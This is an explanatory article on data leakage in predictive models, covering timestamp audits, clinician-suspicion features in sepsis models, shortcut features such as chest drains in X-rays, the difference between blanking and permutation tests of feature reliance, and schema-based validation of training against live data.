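The relevant time is when the database stored the value, which can be much later than the time recorded next to it. A nurse might draw blood at 8:00 and the laboratory might report the result at 9:30, but the record may date the result 8:00. Ramadan and colleagues found that many timestamps in medical data don't reliably show when anyone knew something, because documentation lags behind events. They recommend ordering each patient's record by storage time alone, so that developers can see the data a live model would have had.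 They also recommend asking clinicians and database staff what each timestamp means.

Many systems overwrite old values, and an analyst who has only the final version of a column can't tell what it contained at time *t*. The analyst then has to leave the feature out or start saving its history and wait until there is enough to use.

*Leakage in data mining* describes a general version of this method. Each value is first tagged, as it comes in, with what it may legitimately help to predict. A *learn-predict separation* then imposes two conditions on the training set. Every input in a row must be legitimate for predicting that row's label, and nothing in the training set may reveal the labels on which the model will later be tested. In the ticket table, the storage time can serve as the tag. The first condition excludes `reviewer_tag`, and the second excludes mistakes such as copying test rows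 into the training data.

The last step of the audit is to publish it. Ramadan and colleagues ask for a short *variable availability statement* in every article, giving the source and assumed timing of each class of variable and explaining how these fit the intended use. For the ticket model, two or three sentences would be enough: the text and product come from the ticket form on arrival, the plan comes from billing as it stood at that moment, and the model uses no tags or resolution codes because staff write them later.

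### How far diagnosis codes alone can go

Ramadan and colleagues also measured what can happen without an audit, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2008 to 2019. Their cohort had 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 admissions (2.0%) ended in death.

The models predicted those deaths from diagnosis codes alone. The team deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory values and medications. They trained the models on the earliest 70% of admissions, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the last 20%. They removed patients from the tuning and test sets who also had admissions in the training set. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Ramadan and colleagues note that these scores beat those of published models that used many other features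 from the same records.

The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for a palliative care encounter by 98. A code for bleeding around the brain with deep coma had a higher estimate, 390, but its confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. The random forest ranked palliative care first and do-not-resuscitate status second, while XGBoost ranked do-not-resuscitate status first and acute respiratory failure second.

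These codes leak in different ways. Brain death is nearly the outcome itself. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status are annotation-like features because they record a decision by people who already thought the patient might die.

A stranger example is a superficial injury to the cornea, which came 17th in XGBoost's ranking. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that when doctors take the time to document such a minor injury, the patient is probably stable. If so, deleting only the alarming codes would still leave information about the outcome in the table.

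At admission the hospital has not yet assigned any of these codes, so a model that used only them would do no better than chance, like the ticket model that had only the tag. Codes from earlier visits could improve on that, but they would not record a cardiac arrest that hasn't happened yet.

Ramadan and colleagues measured how often researchers make this mistake by reviewing papers that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with the most cited per year, until they had 100 studies that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted something that would happen during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite warnings in both datasets' documentation. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, where documentation is often worse, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence for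 this. Their review recorded only whether a study used the codes, not how much the codes inflated its results, and a code for diabetes presumably inflates a result much less than one for brain death.

### Can a present-on-admission flag rescue the codes?

Hospital coders can flag whether the patient already had each diagnosed condition on arrival. Keeping only the codes marked as present on arrival seems like an easy way to remove the late ones.

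Deschepper, Waegeman and colleagues took this approach in *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020), with 34,671 admissions to Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, 919 of which ended in death. They kept the flagged codes and codes for things that are always present on arrival, such as a penicillin allergy. A random forest trained on these codes had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.977 for one trained on all the codes known at discharge.

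Then they removed the 1,063 patients with a do-not-resuscitate or palliative-care code at admission, reasoning that doctors need no warning about them, and the AUROC fell to 0.879. This comparison changes the patients as well as the features, so the drop isn't due only to the two kinds of code. Still, it suggests that a good part of the original score came from deaths the staff already expected.

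Ramadan and colleagues reject the flag as a solution. They quote rules from the US agency that runs Medicare, which require coders to assign the flag after the diagnosis codes. So although the flag records when a condition began, a coder may add it weeks later.

In their own example, a patient arrives with unspecified abdominal pain. Doctors later diagnose appendicitis, and the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. The appendicitis was presumably there on arrival, so a coder could correctly flag it as such. A training table limited to flagged codes would contain "appendicitis" for this patient, but a live model at admission would receive only "abdominal pain".

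The two groups disagree less about the facts than this suggests. According to Deschepper and colleagues, coders in Belgian hospitals search the whole record and rely heavily on the discharge letter. The paper recommends the model for practical use only "if real-time available", and that condition isn't met. The figure of 0.948 is best read as what a model could achieve if every patient arrived with a complete and correct list of diagnoses. That assumption is roughly true for a broken leg or long-standing diabetes, but not for a disease that takes three days to identify.

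Codes from earlier admissions are a safer source of diagnoses, provided that nobody revised them later in a dispute with an insurer. The doctors' running list of the patient's problems is also safer, if the system timestamps its entries. MIMIC has no such list and no record of how its codes changed, so researchers who use it cannot rebuild the codes as they stood at admission.

### Features that fill in because a doctor is worried

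Storage times are enough to decide whether a model can use a diagnosis code, but they do not help much with a model that runs repeatedly. A hospital's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives, may score each patient every 15 minutes. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 2:00, the order is in the database at 2:15, and the rules so far allow the model to use it. But the doctor ordered the drugs because of suspected sepsis, so a high score at 2:15 adds no new information.

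LeDataSciFi's course page *Data Leakage Defined* gives an example from outside medicine, in which a bank predicts loan defaults partly from which employee last contacted the customer. If that employee specializes in troubled loans, the bank already expected a default when it assigned the case.

The best-studied example is the sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Version 1, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that ran in hundreds of US hospitals, and its inputs included antibiotics. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

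The study behind that remark is Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The team collected the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a doctor had recognized the danger. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

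For each stay, the team took the highest score the model had given up to some cutoff. Then they moved the cutoff earlier:

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

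The last AUROC is no better than chance, but the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is not due only to the loss of clues that clinicians already suspected sepsis. An earlier cutoff also removes ordinary information, since septic patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. It also leaves fewer scores from which to take the highest.

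Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing that depended on doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much doctors' suspicion added to the AUROC of Epic's model, and probably a fairer one than the full 0.15. The comparison model's AUROC of 0.51 also shows how little those data revealed about sepsis before doctors had noticed it.

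The Epic model's AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make that order more informative to a model.

Alerts also came late in practice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston hospitals in 2023, when version 1 was live. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. This doesn't prove that the alerts depended on doctors' actions, because a model based only on blood pressure and temperature could be late too. Staff could also see the alerts, so an early alert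 may have prompted an order that raised later scores.

Epic defended version 1 in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* by citing published work in which the odds of dying of sepsis fell by 44% and antibiotics arrived about 40 minutes sooner. A model can be useful without telling doctors anything new, for example by reminding a busy team to act. But the mortality figure matches a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider at high risk of bias in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That study identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and hospitals that are paying more attention to sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases.

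### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 that replaced the logistic regression with a boosted ensemble of decision trees. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also changed the definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, Sepsis-3. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before use.

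It is less clear whether version 2 still uses antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name them as a possible cause of version 1's poor performance and write that version 2 "addressed prior methodological concerns", but they do not list its inputs. Dutta and colleagues give the broad classes: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication administration, procedures and prior use. The model therefore still receives some information about treatment, but these accounts do not establish whether that includes antibiotics, so it would be premature to credit version 2's results to their removal.

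Version 2's results are much better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after it went live. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted scores up to the onset of sepsis, and was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they moved the cutoff to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

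These figures aren't directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47, because the definition of sepsis and the patients had changed. But version 1 was still running silently at the same four hospitals, and version 2 did better at all of them, both before onset and before recognition.

The 0.80 to 0.90 range calls for caution for several reasons. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone eventually orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so the study could not include sepsis that doctors missed altogether. The alerts were live, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led staff to order the tests and drugs that define a case. They also had to exclude septic patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

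Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

The paper's discussion reports no significant loss before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. One possible explanation is that the patients differed. The same cutoff raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38, and this measure tends to rise when more of the patients have the disease. If the lactate analysis covered a sicker group, sepsis would be more common in it and the patients harder to rank. The drop to 0.75 would then be weaker evidence of the model's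 use of lactate orders than it seems.

The choice of cutoff matters because formal onset comes late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert three hours before formal onset could therefore come four hours after a clinician would have started treatment.

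Besides checking timing, an auditor should therefore ask whether someone who already suspected the outcome would be more likely to create the value. The answer is plainly yes for a drug order or a `reviewer_tag`, but it can be less clear for other features. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that suspicion prompts many measurements, so the mere existence of a laboratory value can reveal what a doctor was thinking. Fever and a fast heartbeat are not orders, but they may appear when the sepsis is already obvious to anyone at the bedside. A list of forbidden columns can't fully solve this problem, so Kamran and colleagues' method of moving the cutoff is useful alongside the audit.

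The same paper also defends features of this kind. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and the paper argues that a model may use such information too if it can infer it. This is a fair point when the prediction goes to someone who doesn't know what the doctor suspects. For example, a hospital can reasonably use antibiotic orders to forecast how many intensive-care beds it will need tomorrow. The same argument doesn't justify using those orders in an alert to the doctor who wrote them.

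### The hypertension model

A similar question arises about drugs in the model of new hypertension cases, which had an AUROC of 0.870. The original article highlighted demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as predictors, but Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues checked the full ranking in an appendix and found that five of the six most important features were common blood-pressure drugs (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan).

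A timestamp audit would not flag these drugs, since the prescriptions were in the record before the prediction. The critics object that many of the patients taking them may already have had hypertension that nobody had entered as a diagnosis. If so, the model would be predicting when an existing condition would be recorded. Deleting the drug columns would then fix only part of the problem, because those patients would still be labeled as new cases. Removing the patients from the study would fix the labels too.

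In their letter, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues do not show how much of the 0.870 depended on the drugs, and they ask the original team for a corrected figure. To show how large such an effect can be, they used a different task, predicting which COVID-19 patients would go into intensive care. One input was mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after a patient is in intensive care. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of positive predictions that were correct from 49% to 17%.

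They also argue that no statistical method can point out leakage, and that researchers need an account of how each feature comes to be related to the outcome over time. This goes a little too far, since *Leakage in data mining* offers ways to detect leakage in data that the analyst did not collect. But a ranking of important features can only show which ones might be leaking, and here someone had to recognize the names of the drugs to see what was wrong.

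### How common leakage is in published research

The figure of 37 in 92 covers one kind of leakage in one family of datasets. The broadest count for research as a whole comes from a list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of May 2024, the list contained 41 papers, across 30 fields, that report errors in their own or others' work. The errors affected 648 papers in total. In Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey, the totals were 17 fields and 294 affected papers.

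Neither total is an estimate of how often leakage occurs, because every paper on the list reports a search that found errors. Most entries concern other faults, such as the lack of a separate test set, and only 7 of the 41 mention illegitimate features, the category that includes `reviewer_tag`. Those seven cover 228 affected papers, 156 of which come from a single review of research on predicting legal decisions. Most of the seven also list other faults, so the number of papers with illegitimate features could be well below 228. Two entries, covering one paper each, list illegitimate features as the only problem, and one of these is the letter about hypertension.

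Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses in four prominent affected papers, which had reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression. One paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs, and the other three mishandled missing values. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

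According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. The page recommends that researchers fill in a *model info sheet*, a template for the specific arguments needed to rule out each type of leakage. The sheet requires more than an availability statement, but researchers can get either one wrong, and readers can check them only with access to the data and code.

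## Measuring how far a model relies on a suspect feature

An audit can tell the support desk that `reviewer_tag` will be blank in live use, but not how much this will hurt. A model that barely uses the tag may be fine to launch, while one that gets most of its accuracy from the tag is not. The team can find out before launch by computing three scores on the same held-out tickets:

- The *full score* comes from the model with every input filled in. This is the ordinary test score.
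- The *blanked score* comes from the same model after the team has set `reviewer_tag` to its live value in every held-out row. This step is the *blanking test*.
- The *retrained score* comes from a new model that never had the tag, either in training or in testing.

In the linear example from Zhou and colleagues, the live system replaces *X*₁ with zero. The model's exact mean squared error is 1 with every input and 10 with *X*₁ set to zero, compared with 1.9 for a model trained without *X*₁.

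| Gap | What it measures | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full to blanked | What the model loses at launch | 9 |
| Blanked to retrained | What the team gets back by retraining without the feature | 8.1 |
| Full to retrained | What the feature adds that the other inputs cannot replace | 0.9 |

Comparing only the full and retrained scores here would show that the information in *X*₁ hardly matters, but would miss that the existing model fails without *X*₁. It fails because training with *X*₁ also shaped the weight on *X*₂.

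The blanked score depends on what replaces the missing tag, because different substitutes lead to different predictions. The safest method is to delete the tag from the raw held-out records and run them through the code that prepares live tickets, so that the test uses the same substitute as live use. Any column computed from the tag must also be blanked.

AUROC alone can also fail to show the damage, because a blank tag leaves the order of the tickets unchanged if tag and text are independent given the label. The team should therefore also compare the average predicted probability with the actual escalation rate, or count how many tickets the model flags before and after blanking.

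### Why shuffling gives a different answer

Many teams already have feature importance scores, but these can be a poor measure of reliance on a suspect feature. Some are calculated from inside the model, such as how much a feature's splits reduced the training error in a set of decision trees. These scores describe how the model uses the feature when it is filled in, and their calculation doesn't include blank values.

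*Permutation importance* is closer to the blanking test. The analyst shuffles one column among the held-out rows and records how far the score falls. But shuffling only moves the "looks serious" tags to random tickets, so about one ticket in ten still has a tag, while no live ticket will have one.

Tanaka and colleagues prove a formula that makes the difference clear, for a feature that says nothing about the label once the other inputs are known. Let *h* be the model's prediction and *y* the label. Let *h̄* be the prediction averaged over the values that the feature takes in live use, with the other inputs held fixed. Then

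E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²].

The last term is the error that the useless feature adds by making the prediction vary. It is zero in the blanking test, because a blank is constant, but shuffling makes it positive. In the linear example, shuffling *X*₁ leaves the first term at 10 and adds 9, because multiplying a random number with variance 1 by the model's weight of 3 gives a variance of 9. The shuffled error is 19, nearly twice the error that the live system would produce.

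The same thing happens to the ranking of tickets. Suppose the text alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. After shuffling, two random tickets have the same tag value about 82% of the time, so the text still decides their order. In the other 18% of pairs, the tag multiplies one ticket's odds by about 890 relative to the other's, which outweighs almost any message. Because shuffling assigned the tags at random, the order of these pairs is nearly random too. The AUROC falls to about 0.75, whereas blanking leaves it at 0.80.

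Shuffling can also make the loss look too small. In the model that has only the tag, the average prediction stays at 10% after shuffling but falls to 1.1% after blanking. If the live system writes −999 for a missing number, blanking can do far more harm than shuffling, because shuffling only reuses values from the held-out rows, and none of those rows contains a value like −999.

### All three scores in a published experiment

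Tanaka and colleagues made this kind of comparison with models that choose between optimization algorithms, which search for the lowest value of an unknown function by trying points. The model gets 59 features, computed from the function's values at 500 sample points, and predicts the probability that one algorithm will beat another.

The two algorithms in the main experiment, BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead, use only the order of the values they find. If two points have the values 2 and 5, the algorithms behave as they would if the values were 20 and 21, because the first point is better in both cases. A *strictly increasing transformation* changes the values but keeps their order, so each algorithm, started from the same random seed, tries the same points as before, and the same algorithm wins. The team reran both algorithms to check, and the probability that the model had to predict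 was identical for all 240 test problems.

The features are less stable. Of the 59, 36 depend only on the positions of the sample points or the order of their values, and these did not change. The other 23, which include descriptions of how the values are distributed, did. The team trained a model on 2,400 untransformed problems and scored it by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is what you get by always predicting the average:

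| Model and test problems | R² |
|---|---|
| All 59 features, original problems | 0.85 |
| All 59 features, transformed problems | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 unchanging features, either set | 0.45 |

Since the right answers stayed the same, the whole drop of 0.62 comes from the model's reliance on the 23 features that changed. The model also had the 36 stable features, yet it did worse than a model that had only those.

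The middle score is not quite a blanked score, because the 23 features still vary after the transformation, which adds extra error, as shuffling does. It also depends on which transformations the team draws. Four further draws gave values between −0.04 and 0.13, so the drop to 0.23 was the smallest of the five. Two other models showed the same pattern as the neural network in the main experiment. A random forest and XGBoost both fell from 0.83 to 0.17, but scored 0.43 and 0.41 respectively with only the stable features.

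The restricted model's 0.22 advantage is less certain than the drop. All the test problems are variants of the 24 mathematical functions used in training. When the team allowed for a different choice of functions, the 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.35 to 1.09, but the interval for the advantage ran from −0.10 to 0.62. On functions missing from the training data, every version of the model did worse than always predicting the average.

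About half of the remaining gap, from 0.85 down to 0.45, arose because the restricted model had lost legitimate information about the order of the values, which was in the same columns as the shortcut. When the team replaced the values with their ranks and computed all 59 features from those, the model scored 0.66 on both sets of problems. A model given both versions of the features still relied on the shortcut, scoring 0.85 on the original problems and 0.25 on the transformed ones.

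### When the suspect features define the label

In two public autism screening datasets, the label is based on the suspect features. Each record contains ten questionnaire answers, a total score computed from them, some demographic details, and a label that depends on whether the score passed a cutoff. The label is a screening result, not a doctor's diagnosis, but researchers have reported accuracies above 95% on these data as if they were detecting autism.

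Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, merged the two datasets into 7,129 records and trained new models on three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |

Among the 1,054 toddlers, the 728 who scored above 3 all had a positive label, and the other 326 all had a negative one. In the dataset of older children and adults, everyone with a positive label had scored at least 6, but so had 1,076 people with a negative label. Ben Ammar and Karamti call the cutoff of 6 an approximate rule. But several models that had the score made essentially no mistakes on the merged data, so a different cutoff would probably fit the older group almost exactly.

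Removing the score by itself lowers performance by only 0.054, because the answers contain nearly the same information. A team that tested the score alone would decide that it was unimportant. Blanking can mislead in the same way if a model's weight is spread over two columns with the same information and the team blanks only one. If software at the support desk fills in a `queue` column from the reviewer's tag, the team has to blank both columns together, or drop both and retrain.

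The audit retrained its models for every set of inputs, so it never tested a model trained with the questionnaire on records where the questionnaire was blank. It therefore doesn't show what such a model would predict for a child whose parents have not filled it in. If they have filled it in, no model is needed, because adding up the answers gives the result.

The same study shows how far shuffling and retraining can disagree. Among the demographic features were age and a separate age group (toddler, child, adolescent or adult). Shuffling the age group lowered the AUROC by 0.194, but training a model without it lowered the AUROC by only 0.072. The shuffled data contain toddlers labeled as adults, which the model had never seen, whereas a retrained model can get much of the same information from age. Shuffling age cost 0.153. Together the two losses come to 0.347, which is more than the model's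 entire advantage over chance, so importance scores like these are not shares that one can add up. (The shuffling used XGBoost and the retraining apparently used a similar method, but their starting scores differed by only 0.004.)

Even the demographics-only score is inflated. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group, so a model can do fairly well by using age to infer which dataset a record came from. Within each dataset, demographics gave an AUROC of 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. The retrained score is a fair baseline only if the remaining features have also passed an audit.

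### Chest drains, where there is no column to blank

A chest drain in an X-ray is a pattern of pixels that is difficult to paint out convincingly. Researchers have instead sorted the images by whether they show a drain and compared the model's scores across the groups.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known result, an AUROC for collapsed lung of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. The model was a standard neural network for reading chest X-rays, trained on a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labeled the test images for drains. By these labels, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly described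 patients whom doctors had already treated.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in a model trained on another collection, CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.81 on a mixture of cases with and without drains, 0.85 on those with drains and 0.77 on those without. When they tested this model on images from the older study's collection, the gap widened. The AUROC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

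These comparisons are weaker than a blanking test because patients with and without drains also differ in other ways. Doctors are presumably more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so a model that ignored drains might still show some of the gap.

In August 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reported an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, on the same collection that Oakden-Rayner's team had used. The difference of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 found in the older study. The two studies differ in at least three other ways, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models have stopped using drains.

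An AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones, so its value depends on which negatives are in each group. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used only negatives without drains, so a drain helped the model pick out positives only in the test set whose positives had drains. The MedCLIP study divided its negatives as well as its positives by drain, so every image in one group had a drain and no image in the other did. Drains therefore could not help the model rank images within either group, and a model that relied heavily on them could still score about equally well in both.

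The reported figures support this reading. The overall AUROC was 0.839, but it would have been about 0.830, the weighted average of the two group scores, if both groups had shared the same negatives.

MedCLIP is an image model pre-trained on other collections of X-rays. The team left it unchanged and trained only linear classifiers on its outputs, which gave the system less opportunity to learn about drains in this collection.

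For images without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another neural network. The team inspected five images and found a visible drain in three that the network had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes mix the two groups and shrink the gap between them. The labels also put a drain in 46% of the images without a collapsed lung, which seems high.

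A more direct test compares a model's performance on the images that a drain-based rule gets right with its performance on those the rule gets wrong. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets from CheXpert in which 75% of collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. They then tested each model on two groups of images. In one, every collapsed lung had a drain and no other image did. In the other, every image had a drain except those of collapsed lungs.

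A network trained in full had an AUROC of 0.995 when the drain agreed with the diagnosis and 0.226, far below chance, when the drain contradicted it. Given an image of an untreated collapsed lung and an image with a drain but no collapse, the network rated the second as more likely to show a collapse about 77% of the time. A classifier on top of a frozen pre-trained model, which is closer to the MedCLIP setup, scored 0.898 and 0.642 in the same two cases. With the same training images, the type of model made a large difference to the measured reliance on drains, though the frozen model still relied on them.

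These numbers probably exaggerate what would happen in a hospital. Kina and Petersen used another network to label the drains and kept only the images it was most confident about, so the drains in their data are probably unusually easy to see. The test set also had only 100 images, spread over four groups.

All of these tests need somebody to suspect drains and label them, and most datasets have no such labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the network's internal representations of the collapsed-lung images. In one cluster with many errors, only 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. A person looking through the two clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the problem, but clustering can only suggest where to look, and a person still has to recognize what the images have in common. On a set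 of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the groups that mattered.

### Searching text for the answer

In text, an analyst can often search for the suspect wording and replace it with a neutral placeholder. At the support desk, the wording might be a line such as "passing this to a senior engineer" that staff pasted into the message before the export.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on 981 synthetic counseling dialogues in *Note2Narr*. They had used a language model to write the dialogues from counselors' notes on 224 university students, and then trained classifiers to predict each student's diagnosis and its severity. If the dialogues simply stated the diagnosis, the classifiers would learn little beyond picking out that statement.

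The team first searched for label codes, label field names and exact copies of the labels, and found none. They also confirmed that no student appeared in both the training and test data. Next they looked for ordinary wording that reveals the label. Records for 14 students (6%) had a severity term near the name of the student's actual condition, as in "moderate depression", and records for 47 (21%) had phrases such as "diagnosed with".

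Masking all of this wording barely changed the classifiers' scores on the main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged over 19 labels. The best classifier scored 0.405 both before and after masking, and no classifier's score changed by more than 0.005. The team kept the data split and model settings fixed, so they presumably retrained each classifier on the masked text, which would make this a comparison of full and retrained scores.

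Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the classifiers did not depend solely on explicit diagnostic wording. The dialogues can still leak the label, however, because the software that wrote them had the diagnosis. It used the diagnosis to constrain the events it invented, and a supervising component checked that each dialogue matched the student's label. Any part of a dialogue can therefore contain information about the label, including which symptoms the student mentions and what goes wrong in the dormitory, and no list of forbidden words will remove it. In live use, a new student seeing a counselor has no diagnosis to shape the conversation.

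The test could also have missed a modest effect. If 6% of the 45 test students had their condition named outright, that is about three students. The 95% interval for the best masked score runs from 0.341 to 0.559, so a change of a few hundredths would be hard to detect.

### When the lost signal may be legitimate

A large drop in performance after removing features does not prove that the features were shortcuts. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained models to recognize faults in steam traps, the valves that let water out of steam pipes while keeping the steam in. The labels came from rules applied to temperature, sound and the valves' opening and closing, which the models' features also measure. Nobody inspected the valves to create the labels.

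The team first removed the features most obviously tied to the labels, which left 108. The best model's macro-F1, an average over the fault categories that ranges from 0 to 1, was then 0.882. Removing 27 more features, including temperature differences and measures of how often a valve opened, lowered it to 0.500.

Those 27 features may have let the model reconstruct the labeling rules, but an engineer would also look at them to find a faulty valve. Malet and colleagues say their comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and more retraining on the same labels could not either. Separating them would require labels from another source, such as inspections of the valves.

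For `reviewer_tag`, the team can postpone this question. The live model will lose whatever the tag contributed, legitimate or not, and the blanked score already includes that loss. The question matters again if the desk considers running the model after the first review instead of on arrival. The gap between the full and retrained scores then estimates how much accuracy the model would gain from the wait.

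## Comparing training data with live data through a schema

The blanking test shows how much a feature matters, but a team will only run it on features they already suspect. To find other mismatches, the team can compare the training data with the live data in every column. Engineers usually build this comparison around a *schema*, a machine-checked statement of which features must be present, how often, and with what types and values.

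*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a schema-based system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. Its core library, TensorFlow Data Validation, is open source, as Colyer notes in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. The software drafts a schema from the training data, and a person edits it. The team then checks new data against the schema, matches training and live records of the same case, and compares the distribution of each feature between the two datasets.

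### Drafting and editing the schema

The software first records how many rows in each column of the training data have a value, the type of the values, and the most common values. If a column has a value in every row, the draft schema makes it required. If a text column has only a few distinct values, the draft lists them as the allowed values.

The draft needs editing because rules that fit one month's data exactly tend to reject good data the next month. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) gives the example of a column of dates from March 2019. TensorFlow Data Validation drafted a rule that allowed only the dates already in the column, so April 1 would set off a false alarm. On production data at Microsoft, the tool's unedited drafts raised false alarms on more than 90% of text columns, and those from Deequ, a similar tool from Amazon, did so on more than 20%. The versions tested are now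 about six years old.

People also make mistakes when they write schema rules. Song and He asked five experienced programmers to write text patterns as rules for 20 columns. Two failed completely. The other three spent about two minutes per column, and on average only 47% of their rules raised no false alarm. Listing the values of a support desk's tag is much easier than describing an unfamiliar machine-generated code, but the team should still try an edited schema on some good data before relying on it.

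For the ticket model, the edited schema might look like this, with the tag simplified to two values as before:

| Feature | Type | Rows with a value | Allowed values | Largest allowed change in any value's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | Text | All | Any | None set |
| Product | Category | All | Current product list | 5 points |
| Customer's plan | Category | At least 99% | Free, basic, business | 1 point |
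| Number of earlier tickets | Whole number | All | 0 or more | None set |
| `reviewer_tag` | Category | All | "looks serious", "none" | 1 point |
| Escalated (the label) | Yes or no | All in training, none in live use | Yes, no | None set |

Google's system also lets engineers record whether a feature is experimental, in production or being phased out, because a missing production feature is more serious than a missing experimental one.

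A schema drafted from training data lists `reviewer_tag` as required because every training row has a tag. The draft can't show whether live tickets will have one, and the person editing it may well leave the field as required. That mistake is useful at this stage, because live tickets without a tag will then violate the schema.

### Presence, type and allowed values

Whether they do violate it depends on what the live system sends in place of the tag:

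| Live value on every ticket | Presence | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No column, or a null | Alert | Not checked | Not checked |
| The number 0 | Pass | Alert | Not checked |
| An empty piece of text | Pass | Pass | Alert |
| "none" | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row is the most dangerous case. A programmer may well make "none" the default to avoid errors from missing values, and reviewers also enter "none" for ordinary tickets. Each live ticket is then valid on its own, so the problem is visible only across many tickets.

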